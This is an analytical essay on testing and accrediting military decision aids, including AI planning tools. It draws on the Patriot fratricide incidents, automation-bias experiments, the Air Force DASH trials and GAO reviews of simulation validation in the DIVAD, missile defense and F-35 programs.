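Patriot is an American air-defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the launch, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, gives the history of the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). An engineer at the main contractor told him that its logic was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes,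 where friendly aircraft also fly and the computer is much more likely to misidentify something.

The mode was therefore an inherited assumption, and the Army at first distrusted it. Early studies that Hawley worked on found it unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the mode. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army began to trust it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

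Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's computer mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of the British inquiry, attributes the mistake to the computer's rules for recognizing these missiles. The rules covered the many types available worldwide, rather than the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending jet fitted them.

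Two other checks failed. The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew therefore lacked a full picture of the airspace and could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery.

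The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. They fired within the rules of engagement and killed both men aboard the aircraft. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check again before firing. Hawley describes how this arrangement contributed to the next shootdown. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so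 the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley thought the officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A rehearsal with ordinary crews might have exposed that the safeguard depended on one person remembering a setting.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, found three shortfalls. First, the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, air-defense systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone." Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war in which it engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

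Those numbers show how an accurate system could do so much harm. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But it engaged only 11 targets, so 18 percent of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only the rate per sortie would trust the next alarm, but would want to check it after learning the rate per engagement.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, and recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful about that remedy, arguing that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within a minute, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He wants crews to practice on difficult cases so that they learn when to doubt the system, rather than repeat what an Army inquiry called "rote drills." The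 Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Such incidents had also occurred in operational tests before the war, and the Army had not acted on them.

### What experiments show about officers and doctors

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with military participants. In May 2025, they asked 236 West Point cadets to sort pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

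In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates the problem because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI, so there were about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The paper's total is 516, which suggests that it includes nearly all of them.

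The cadets' advantage may not come from their training. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, and the public 52 percent, which is close to guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they did not test what caused it. Michael Horowitz, one of the three researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

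The researchers also described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing, but the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with a "tested" adviser and 4.6 percent with one described as still undergoing testing. The public hardly reacted to the label. An accreditation letter could affect officers as the label affected cadets, making them more willing to follow the tool even in a case that its tests never covered.

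A little knowledge of AI may also be risky. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. A one-hour introduction to a new tool could therefore make some users trust it too much.

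Research on soldiers is limited, so an accreditor also has to use medical studies. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which even experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The 27 radiologists in the experiment rated mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced.

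Newer studies test how doctors perform with language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. The paper's own study gave doctors AI suggestions during simulated consultations and also found signs of overreliance.

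Written explanations do not reliably keep people from trusting a wrong answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a biased answer from a model often kept their first diagnosis or gave a worse one, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The study's estimates are too imprecise to establish much beyond the direction of the effect. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, also concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to the review, and a course of action is much harder to check than a picture of an aircraft.

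### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared machine and human planning in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, in summer 2025, six companies and one military team built tools that match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that an AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

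Claude also cautioned that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable." The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a tool that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. A tired officer could easily miss such an error, because the plan looks sensible unless he thinks of the weather.

The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favorable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as the humans, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were 70 percent valid, and at that rate 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need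 five hours to check all 300. The software's speed is therefore a poor measure of how fast a staff can reach a sound decision.

The department added that changing one algorithm would have raised the 70 percent to more than 90. The developers would need to test the change on new problems to confirm that.

The third experiment, in the fall of 2025, produced the most quoted numbers. According to Henley in the Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid," compared with 48 percent of the humans'. The humans took around 19 minutes.

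Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the human operators often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company with the 97 percent score had reformatted all the data and "translated all the narratives" so that its software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

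The comparison has other weaknesses. It sets the best of several tools against the operators' overall result, which favors the software. Weather, which had caused problems for the software in the second experiment, was only partly simulated in the third. Operators added its effects by hand, so the high score does not show that the tools can now handle clouds. The Air Force did the evaluation itself and, in its article, did not name the judges, define "viable" or say how many plans they scored.

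Above all, the 97 percent figure applies to the software's plans, not to the decisions of officers who used them. The second experiment made the right comparison, between human-only teams and teams that had the tools, but the Air Force did not publish how many bad plans the officers caught. In July 2026 it ran another experiment, with baseline runs and runs using companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured the planning process in each run, but gives no figures for accuracy.

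### When the judges share the assumptions

The DASH scores seem to rest on experts' opinions of whether a plan would work. This is face validation, in which experts judge whether a model's behavior looks right without a measured comparison. Hall and Turner think almost every validation should end with some expert judgment, because somebody has to decide whether a match with the test data is good enough. They recommend showing the experts whatever test results exist, along with comparisons with other models and an extensive sensitivity analysis. They also suggest limiting the panel to fewer than eight or ten active members to minimize long, mostly irrelevant discussions.

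One of Hall and Turner's examples shows how much experts rely on what they already expect. A real missile and a simulated one both missed the target, but they flew very different paths. For about three seconds the real missile's instruments recorded wild accelerations, perhaps because of vibration, and Hall and Turner found the simulation "more believable than the test data" for that period. They may well be right. But an expert who trusts a familiar expectation over a measurement will also do so when the expectation is wrong. Officers who learned the three-to-one rule at staff college will probably approve of an aid that applies it.

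A blind comparison prevents judges from favoring or penalizing plans because a machine produced them. The accreditor has somebody retype every human and machine plan in the same format, mixes them and gives them to judges who do not know which is which. Two judges score each plan separately, and the accreditor reports how often they agree. Blinding does not correct for beliefs that all the judges share, so the panel needs people with different experience, such as a truck company commander, an allied officer or somebody who has played the enemy in exercises. None of the judges should work for the developer or the office that wants the tool.

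The accreditor can also test the judges by planting flaws in some of the plans. Suppose the judges find eight of 20 planted flaws, or 40 percent. If they also find six flaws that nobody planted, the plans probably contained about 15 such flaws (6 ÷ 0.4), and the judges missed about nine of them. This estimate assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to spot as the real ones, so somebody other than the judges should base the planted flaws on mistakes the tool has made.

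### A user test with planted errors

The same method works with the people who will use the aid. Suppose an accreditor wants to test an aid that plans supply routes, and recruits 40 two-person teams from ordinary brigade staffs. Each team plans ten supply movements, five with the aid and five without. Half the teams start with the aid, and the accreditor rotates the movements so that each is planned equally often with and without it.

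One case in each set of five contains a false assumption. The road database shows a bridge that can carry 60 tons, but an engineer's report from the previous day, in the same folder, gives a limit of 10 tons. The aid reads only the database, so it misses the report, much as the target database reportedly never received the correction about the school at Minab. Teams without the aid get the database as a printout, so both groups have the same false entry and the same means of finding it. A team counts as catching the error only if it states the lower limit before the deadline, because it could also avoid the bridge by chance.

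The planted case never comes first, so the teams have time to form an opinion of the aid. Logisticians from outside the brigade judge the other plans without knowing which teams used it. The results below are invented.

| Result | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable plans in sound cases | 120 of 160 (75%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| False assumptions caught | 30 of 40 (75%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
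| Average time per case | 40 minutes | 12 minutes |

The difference of 30 points in the catch rate is almost three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The aid helps when the database is right and hurts when it is wrong. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the database is wrong, a share we can call p, and on how much worse a missed false assumption is than an ordinary bad plan, a factor we can call k. The expected harm is the same with and without the aid when:

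0.10(1 − p) + 0.55kp = 0.25(1 − p) + 0.25kp

If the two failures are equally bad (k = 1), the aid is the better choice until a third of all cases contain a false assumption. If missing a false assumption is 50 times as bad, because a convoy falls into a river, the aid does more harm than good once about 1 case in 100 contains a false assumption. The accreditor can estimate p, the share of cases with a false assumption, by checking a random sample of database entries, but the commander has to choose k.

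A variant of the test can also measure whether users reject good advice. In some cases, the aid recommends a surprising route that is the best one because a new road has opened. In others, it fails to warn of a danger mentioned in the folder, which tests whether people stop looking for problems when the software gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this second kind of error because their participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

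The accreditor should test safeguards in the same way before relying on them. One version of the aid could show the date of the bridge entry, and another could make the team sketch its own route before seeing the recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the most effective designs get users to check the machine's answer independently. If sketching a route raises the catch rate to 29 of 40 but adds 15 minutes, planning with the aid is still faster than planning without it, and the teams catch nearly as many errors as they do on their own.

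Even a careful test probably makes the aid look better than it will in real use. One case in five contains a planted error, far more than most users would meet in a working week, and people who know they are being watched tend to check more. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's help after the Patriot shootdowns, described the crews' work as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic." An accreditor can get closer to those conditions by hiding a single false entry in a long exercise, late on the third night, after the aid has been right a hundred times.

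## How accreditation failed in defense programs

Careful testing takes time, money and access to the tool, and managers who want to field a weapon may not provide them. In the 1980s the US Army justified an air-defense gun with simulations that nobody had compared with the gun's performance in the field. For years, the Missile Defense Agency assessed its defenses partly with models that independent testers had not accredited. In the F-35 fighter program, the testers insisted on a validated simulator, and largely for that reason a major decision was delayed more than four years.

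### The DIVAD gun

The Army wanted the division air defense gun (DIVAD), also called the Sergeant York, to protect ground forces from helicopters and low-flying jets. Ford Aerospace put two 40-millimeter guns and a radar derived from the F-16 fighter's on a tank chassis. GAO (1987) described how simulations had supported the program. In 1977, analysts used ADAGE, a simulation an Army office had built to study the gun, and recommended developing it and giving each division 36. In 1984, another Army office used Carmonette, the small-unit combat simulation that began the chain of models leading to ATLAS, and concluded that the gun made the force more effective, even with the shortfalls found in testing.

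By then the Pentagon had authorized production of 146 guns. It cancelled the program in August 1985 after more testing. That November, a draft report on a new ADAGE analysis still recommended buying the gun.

GAO wanted to know whether an outsider could systematically judge how far to trust a simulation. It did not try to show that better simulations would have stopped the DIVAD, and the Pentagon later pointed out that the simulations were only part of the case for it. At the time, the Secretary of Defense's office had no guidance on judging a simulation's credibility. GAO's staff adapted earlier researchers' checklists into 14 factors and applied them to ADAGE, Carmonette and COMO III, a simulation that the Army had used for the shoulder-fired Stinger missile. The table summarizes their findings.

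| Factor | ADAGE (DIVAD) | Carmonette (DIVAD) | COMO III (Stinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit between the model and the question | Good for comparing air-defense weapons | Poor: built for ground battles | Good, though it had no ground battle |
| 2. Measures of effectiveness | What the guns protected, as well as losses | Mostly losses | Mostly aircraft losses and weapon use |
| 3. Immediate surroundings of the weapon | A division for up to 30 days, with guns that did not move | A battalion for about 25 minutes | Realistic positions, but missile teams did not move |
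| 4. Performance of the weapon | Detailed on firing, indirect on finding targets | Detailed, but ignored aircraft flying past | Detailed on firing, but could not confuse friend with foe |
| 5. The wider battle | Air and ground wars that did not interact | Full ground battle, little on jets | Detailed air war only |
| 6. Mathematics and logic | Serious flaws | Early errors, mostly corrected | Only minor problems |
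| 7. Input data | Some outdated or implausible | Disputed data on spotting aircraft | Reliable on hardware, less so on people |
| 8. Verification | No formal record | No formal record | None identified |
| 9. Statistical quality | 500 runs for each one-on-one case | Usually 10 runs | One run for each scenario |
| 10. Sensitivity testing | Four parameters and several scenarios | More than 50 scenarios | 11 scenarios |
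| 11. Validation | Only against other models | Against other models, and once against a tank trial without the DIVAD | Only the general model, against an Air Force model |
| 12. An organization in charge | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a users' board |
| 13. Documentation | Good until 1978 | Poor | Extensive |
| 14. Disclosure of strengths and weaknesses | Mostly clear | Partial | Mostly clear |

GAO did not weight the factors or combine them into a total score, which would have hidden the difference between a missing manual and a model that addresses the wrong question.

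### What was wrong inside the models

ADAGE worked in two stages. The first simulated one gun against one aircraft many times to find the average chance of a kill. The second used these averages to calculate the results of raids on a whole division over several days. It subtracted losses only at the end of each wave of raids, so a gun destroyed early in a wave kept shooting until the wave ended.

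Suppose ten guns face a wave of four raids. Each raid destroys two guns, and each working gun shoots down an average of 0.1 aircraft per raid. If the model subtracts the lost guns after every raid, the guns shoot down (10 + 8 + 6 + 4) × 0.1 = 2.8 aircraft. If it subtracts them only at the end of the wave, the guns shoot down 10 × 0.1 × 4 = 4, which is 43 percent too many. The error grows with the number of guns lost, so the second method makes a vulnerable gun look better relative to one that survives.

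The averages caused another problem when many aircraft attacked at once. A gun with a 30 percent chance of hitting a lone aircraft will hit an average of 1.2 out of four that arrive an hour apart, but only 0.3 if they arrive together and it has time to engage just one. ADAGE extrapolated from one-on-one results and did not account for this saturation. The analysts took this shortcut because calculating every possible course of a fight between ten guns and ten aircraft would have taken more than ten million steps.

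ADAGE also produced what people involved called the "immortal DIVAD." According to its results, the enemy needed ten times as many missiles to destroy one gun as it did in Carmonette. An Army advisory group found that the analysts had put the DIVAD in a target class of its own, so the simulated helicopters fired all the missiles assigned to that class at a single gun and wasted most of them. The analysts fixed this by grouping the gun with tanks and other armored vehicles. Because the target classes also contained an assumption about enemy tactics, the fix changed which targets the enemy preferred, and this made the advisory group uneasy.

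Carmonette's main fault was that it simulated a battalion with four DIVADs, whereas a division would have 36 spread over a much larger area. Most of the studies also left out enemy jets. The 1985 Carmonette study reported that its results showed "little discrimination between the air defense alternatives," partly because there were so few air-defense weapons in the battle. The results therefore gave little reason to prefer one alternative over another.

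Early versions of the model also squared the gun's chance of a kill by mistake, turning 50 percent into 25. Reviewers from the Army's air defense school caught the error before the main studies. A subtler weakness remained in how the analysts decided they had run the model enough times. They checked that each side's total losses had settled down, but the study was about the DIVAD's performance, and the figures for that varied much more. In several scenarios, their standard deviation was as large as their average. If the guns shoot down an average of two aircraft with a standard deviation of two, ten runs give a standard error of 2 ÷ √10, or about 0.6. The true average could easily be anywhere from about 0.8 to 3.2. The analysts argued that more runs would not necessarily change such small averages much.

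COMO III was the best on mathematics and documentation, and it had the most modest task. A Stinger team has to insert a small battery and coolant unit before firing, and the Army wanted to know how many of these each team should have in wartime. The study simulated 99 Stinger units against more than 300 aircraft. It ran each of its 11 scenarios only once, so nobody could tell how much of the difference between two scenarios was due to chance. GAO called this poor procedure but thought extra runs were probably unnecessary here, because the answer hardly changed from one scenario to the next.

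Some of the Stinger study's scenarios also included DIVADs, and the analysts accepted the DIVAD part of the simulation as accurate without examining it. The number of coolant units used differed noticeably in those scenarios. The differences were small overall and would probably not have changed the Army's choice, but they could have mattered more in a study of which weapon to buy.

### Validating one model against another

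GAO found that validation was weak or nonexistent in all three cases. Nobody had formally compared ADAGE's or Carmonette's results for the DIVAD with real-world data. ADAGE represented a whole division, and the Army did not run tests that large. GAO found no validation of the Stinger simulation.

The Army compared the models with each other instead. At first, ADAGE attributed far more damage to enemy aircraft than Carmonette and other models did. Analysts then adjusted the models to use the same number of missiles and the same size of battle, and the results became reasonably similar. The results diverged again after further changes to Carmonette. Nobody could find the cause because the analysts had changed several things at once.

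Comparing one model with another can expose mistakes, such as the error that made the simulated DIVAD impossible to destroy, but agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. In another comparison, analysts used Carmonette and a second model to design a field test of weapons with thermal sights. The two models disagreed with each other, and neither matched the test. If the Army had adjusted them to agree and stopped there, both would still have been wrong.

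The COMO III system fared better. The Army's and the Air Force's models gave very different estimates of how many aircraft air defenses would shoot down. In 1980 the two services ran both models under the same conditions and got similar results. They traced most of the original gap to different assumptions about how well the weapons worked and how the aircraft would attack. Officials then knew which assumptions to investigate, though not which were right.

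### The Pentagon's response

The Pentagon agreed with 19 of GAO's 21 findings and partly agreed with the other two. It accepted the recommendation to issue guidance on simulations, including routine reviews of their credibility, and agreed to explore requiring a statement about validation with every set of results. It objected mainly that GAO had generalized from three cases, which GAO denied, and that one cannot use a checklist to judge a model apart from its data, its use and the people who run it. It added that the subject was still evolving and "may not be ready for treatment by formal regulation."

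The Defense Science Board reached a similar view two years later in *Improving Test and Evaluation Effectiveness* (1989). It saw no need for a central office to accredit models, because a model's credibility depends on the problem it is used for. It advised the department to stop using simulations to prove or disprove things, and instead to use them to find the conditions that most affect a result and then run real tests under those conditions. For the DIVAD, that could have meant simulating many raids to find when the gun was overwhelmed, and then flying several helicopters at a real gun in those conditions.

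Little of this became a requirement at the time, according to the follow-up record attached to GAO's *DOD Simulations* (1987). GAO counted the recommendation on guidance as implemented, although some offices were still studying it. The Defense Department did not adopt the recommendation on validation statements, explaining that it was revising all its acquisition guidance. The Army stopped using ADAGE and Carmonette, so it no longer had to repair them. The department issued its first instruction on accreditation in 1996, more than eight years after GAO's review.

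### Missile defense without enough flight tests

The Defense Department already had an accreditation policy by the time missile defense became a large program. The missile defense system links satellites, radars, command centers and several kinds of interceptor. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) cannot test it by firing a realistic volley of enemy missiles at the United States, and cost, schedules and test-range limits restrict its flight tests. The agency therefore also relies on ground tests, in which real or replica equipment responds to simulated missiles.

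A separate team, the Operational Test Agency, decides whether to accredit the models for assessing the system. In the team's briefing, *System-Level Accreditation Challenges for the Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)*, Dent and Parsons called the lack of real-world data for many scenarios the team's most challenging obstacle. They also warned that a small error in one part of the simulation can grow as an engagement proceeds. If five linked models each get their step right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain works correctly only about 77 percent of the time (0.95^5), which accrediting each model separately would not reveal.

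Dent and Parsons proposed narrower statements of use. Nobody could accredit the simulation for every threat and every condition, but the team might accredit it for assessing a defense against one country's long-range missiles. If the evidence did not support even that, the team would narrow the statement further or leave it for a later test. This approach is sensible as long as the narrowed statement reaches everyone who receives the results. Otherwise they could use a model accredited for one country's simplest missiles to support a general claim that the defense works.

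GAO's *Missile Defense* (2018) found that the Missile Defense Agency had used many unaccredited models in operational ground tests between 2015 and 2017, although Defense Department policy and the agency's own policy required accreditation. The agency, which had by then received about $132 billion from Congress, was delivering new capabilities based on assessments that included these tests, and it did not tell some decision makers about the models' limitations. An unaccredited model may still be accurate, but GAO objected that using one increased the risk of distorted results and left officials without important information about how the system would perform.

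The department agreed to have the models accredited and to include their status and limitations in the documents that accompany each new capability. In 2021, the testers reported better cooperation, but some models still lacked accreditation, partly because delayed flight tests had postponed the collection of validation data. In February 2022 the MDA's director signed a plan that listed the evidence the testers needed and when they needed it. By August 2023 only a few models remained unaccredited.

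GAO has kept both recommendations open, although the department considers the one on accreditation closed. In December 2024, GAO was still waiting to check whether the documents for a new radar in Alaska would describe the models' limitations. By then the first problem had improved a great deal, but there was no public confirmation that the second had.

In February 2025, Sherman reported in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* that the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), saw gaps in the modeling tools for assessing new interceptors, while the MDA was withdrawing money from a modeling project.

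The latest public assessment, the *Missile Defense System (MDS)* chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), reports that testers are accrediting models faster but that significant gaps remain. Patriot still has no accredited model for these assessments, and nobody has validated the models of intercept debris. In a raid, a radar has to pick out the next warhead among the fragments of the last one. Enemy missiles are also changing faster than the MDA can build targets and models to represent them, a problem DOT&E has noted every year since 2021.

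The office therefore concludes only that the homeland defense can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures, so readers can see the limits of the evidence. In December 2024 the office also disapproved a version of the MDA's test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests.

The regional defenses now have evidence from combat, which the homeland defense lacks. They operated during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and the MDA has analyzed how its systems performed in real events. DOT&E calls this analysis highly valuable for improving the software and the test program. Nobody could have used the outcomes of those events to tune the earlier models. They provide less evidence about an attack on the United States with long-range missiles, which no American interceptor has ever faced in combat.

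### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

Test ranges could not provide enough modern air defenses and enemy aircraft to challenge a group of F-35s, so the test plan called for pilots to fly some of the hardest missions in a simulator. Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, had been developing one called the Verification Simulation. In 2015 the program office abandoned it and assigned Navy engineers at Patuxent River, Maryland, to build a government-owned replacement, the Joint Simulation Environment.

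At that point the program hoped to start operational testing in about two years, but the Pentagon's test office warned that the new simulator would not be ready by then. The engineers had to connect Lockheed's detailed model of the aircraft to government models of enemy radars, missiles and jets, and then show that simulated missions matched real flights. Formal testing began in December 2018 without the simulator. The Pentagon had planned to decide on full-rate production in late 2019 but repeatedly postponed the decision.

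The law supported the testers. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) describes a 1983 rule that, before a major program goes beyond low-rate production, the test office must report to Congress on the adequacy of testing. The program could have asked to drop the simulated missions, but the test office would then have had to report on an aircraft that nobody had tested against the threats it was built to meet.

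The engineers eventually produced the validation evidence, and the testers accredited the simulator for these trials. Pilots completed the 64 required missions in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. The Navy and the Air Force have since adopted the simulator for advanced training because pilots can practice against defenses they could not face on a range. The accreditation for the test missions does not automatically cover this new use.

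The delay did not stop the Pentagon from buying F-35s under the label of low-rate production, and the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 by the time of the decision. If the simulated missions had exposed a serious fault, the services would have had to fix it in aircraft they already owned. The insistence on validation did produce a usable simulator and a completed test, but the results came after the Pentagon had spent most of the money for those aircraft.

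### The recurring causes, and whether AI programs share them

All three programs began validation late. GAO found that the Army did not routinely plan to validate simulations of a weapon's effectiveness in battle, and validated them mainly when somebody questioned a result. Engineers who modeled the DIVAD's mechanics, by contrast, planned validation from the start, and in 1980 the Army checked their models against field tests of the prototypes. So the Army knew how to validate a model, but did not validate the simulations used to decide whether to buy the gun.

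AI programs face similar pressure from the department's 30-day target for bringing in new models. An accreditor who needs about 3,000 checked cases for a tool that ranks targets would have to check 100 a day, starting on the day of release. The policy contains no information on how much testing classified programs complete in that time, so it is evidence only of a risk of failure. A program could reduce the risk by preparing the cases and agreeing on the criteria before the new model arrives.

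The program that wants a favorable review often pays for it or controls the evidence. In 1987, GAO found that the organizations that built the models, or related organizations, had done the validation work. The Army office that reviewed Ford's model of the DIVAD had helped write its specifications. In missile defense, the accrediting team is separate, but it depends on the Missile Defense Agency for data and complained for years about difficulty getting it.

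A review can be useful even when the program office pays for it. In 1983 the Navy's office for the Harpoon antiship missile had the Center for Naval Analyses compare six models of the missile. The Center documented where the models disagreed, told their developers and let them correct mistakes. Some models gave results for large engagements that were unexpected given their results for a single missile. Unlike an office with only one model, the Navy office wanted to choose the best of several, so it had a reason to welcome bad news about the others.

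This cause appears in the DASH experiments with AI planning tools, which the Air Force both ran and judged. The scores may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them.

People also treated a model's past use as proof that it was valid. Carmonette was almost 30 years old when GAO reviewed it, and it had become a standard for checking other models. Analysts had had many chances to find its mistakes, but the program had also changed repeatedly without adequate documentation. Users can tell when a program crashes, but they seldom discover that a simulated battle ended the wrong way. In its reply to GAO, the Pentagon argued that "the more a model is used, the more it is subject to peer review," but conceded that long-term credibility depends on comparison with measured data.

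There is less evidence that officials make this mistake with AI. Most of the public figures about Maven measure demand and speed, and officials have not necessarily offered them as proof of accuracy. The figures could still make officers trust the system more, as the label "tested" did with the West Point cadets.

It is harder to blame anyone for missing real-world data. The Army could not stage a division-sized air battle, and the MDA cannot stage a nuclear attack. But programs made the shortage worse when they delayed flight tests or failed to plan data collection. DOT&E now tells programs they must combine digital models with live data to validate the models and keep them up to date.

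AI programs have this problem mostly with recommended plans, and less with targets that an analyst can check. The public record of civilian harm is also shrinking, as in Somalia. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that the Pentagon's testers also lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies, including AI. This applies more to weapons that must face AI than to AI aids, but testing either requires many of the same specialists.

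Finally, decision makers were not told about limitations that analysts knew about. The 1984 Carmonette report made recommendations that its results did not support well, and did not explain how the model's limitations might have affected them. In 1988, GAO examined the test office's reporting to Congress on major weapons. Every official report it reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and the errors consistently made the tests and the weapons look better than the facts warranted. Thirty years later, the MDA was still leaving some decision makers uninformed about its models.

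Missed or bypassed warnings are the cause of failure that AI programs most clearly seem to share with combat models. If the press accounts of the Minab strike are right, one warning never reached the target database and commanders bypassed others. The DASH experiments are a milder example, because an officer who read only the Air Force's article would know the best tool's score but not that the tool was unready for operational use.

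## Deciding, recording the limits and accrediting again after changes

After the tests, an accreditor has to decide whether to accept the AI aid for its stated use, accept it with limits, require changes or refuse it. The accreditor then has to record the decision where the staff who use the aid will see it, and reopen the decision when the aid or the conditions of its use change.

### Choosing among the four decisions

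Suppose the brigade's road-movement aid must estimate travel time to within 15 percent on at least 90 of 100 practice drives, and it does so on 93. Accepting the aid for lowland roads only would still be a better decision than accepting it without conditions, because five of the seven bad estimates came from the 12 drives on mountain roads.

On lowland roads, the aid was within 15 percent on 86 of 88 drives (98 percent). The accreditor should not record 98 percent as the aid's accuracy, having separated out the mountain drives only after seeing the results. Old results can justify narrowing an aid's use, but claiming that the aid does better than its overall score requires new drives.

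The accreditor could also require a change. If making teams sketch their own route first lets them catch nearly as many false bridge entries as unaided teams do, the accreditor can tell the developers to build that step into the software, and then test the finished version.

It is right to refuse accreditation when no available evidence could support the use, as with an aid that predicts which plan will defeat the enemy, or when an aid would be safe only under limits that nobody will follow.

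Acceptance with limits appeals to everyone involved, because the program gets its tool and the accreditor appears cautious. But limits don't help if they never reach the people who rely on the results, as happened with some missile defense models. They are also weak if they depend on one officer's memory, as the Patriot batteries' standby rule did. The accreditor should therefore name the person or software that will enforce each limit. For example, the brigade's aid could be set not to rank any plan that uses a mountain road.

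### What the record has to contain

The minimum record in the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction has three parts. The first gives the context, including the accreditation criteria, who did the work, and the version, use and data. The second describes the tests and their results, with the assumptions, limitations and risks for the intended use. The third records the decision and who made it.

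The instruction refers to Military Standard 3022, dated 2012, for the format. The standard has templates for four documents: an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, a verification and validation report, and an accreditation report. The department asks its staff to use these templates as far as practical, so that another office can find the same information in the same place.

The record for an AI aid should identify the versions of its language model, standing instructions and databases, which is more detail than a combat model needs. Each can change separately, and a change in any of them can alter the aid's advice while the product keeps the same version number.

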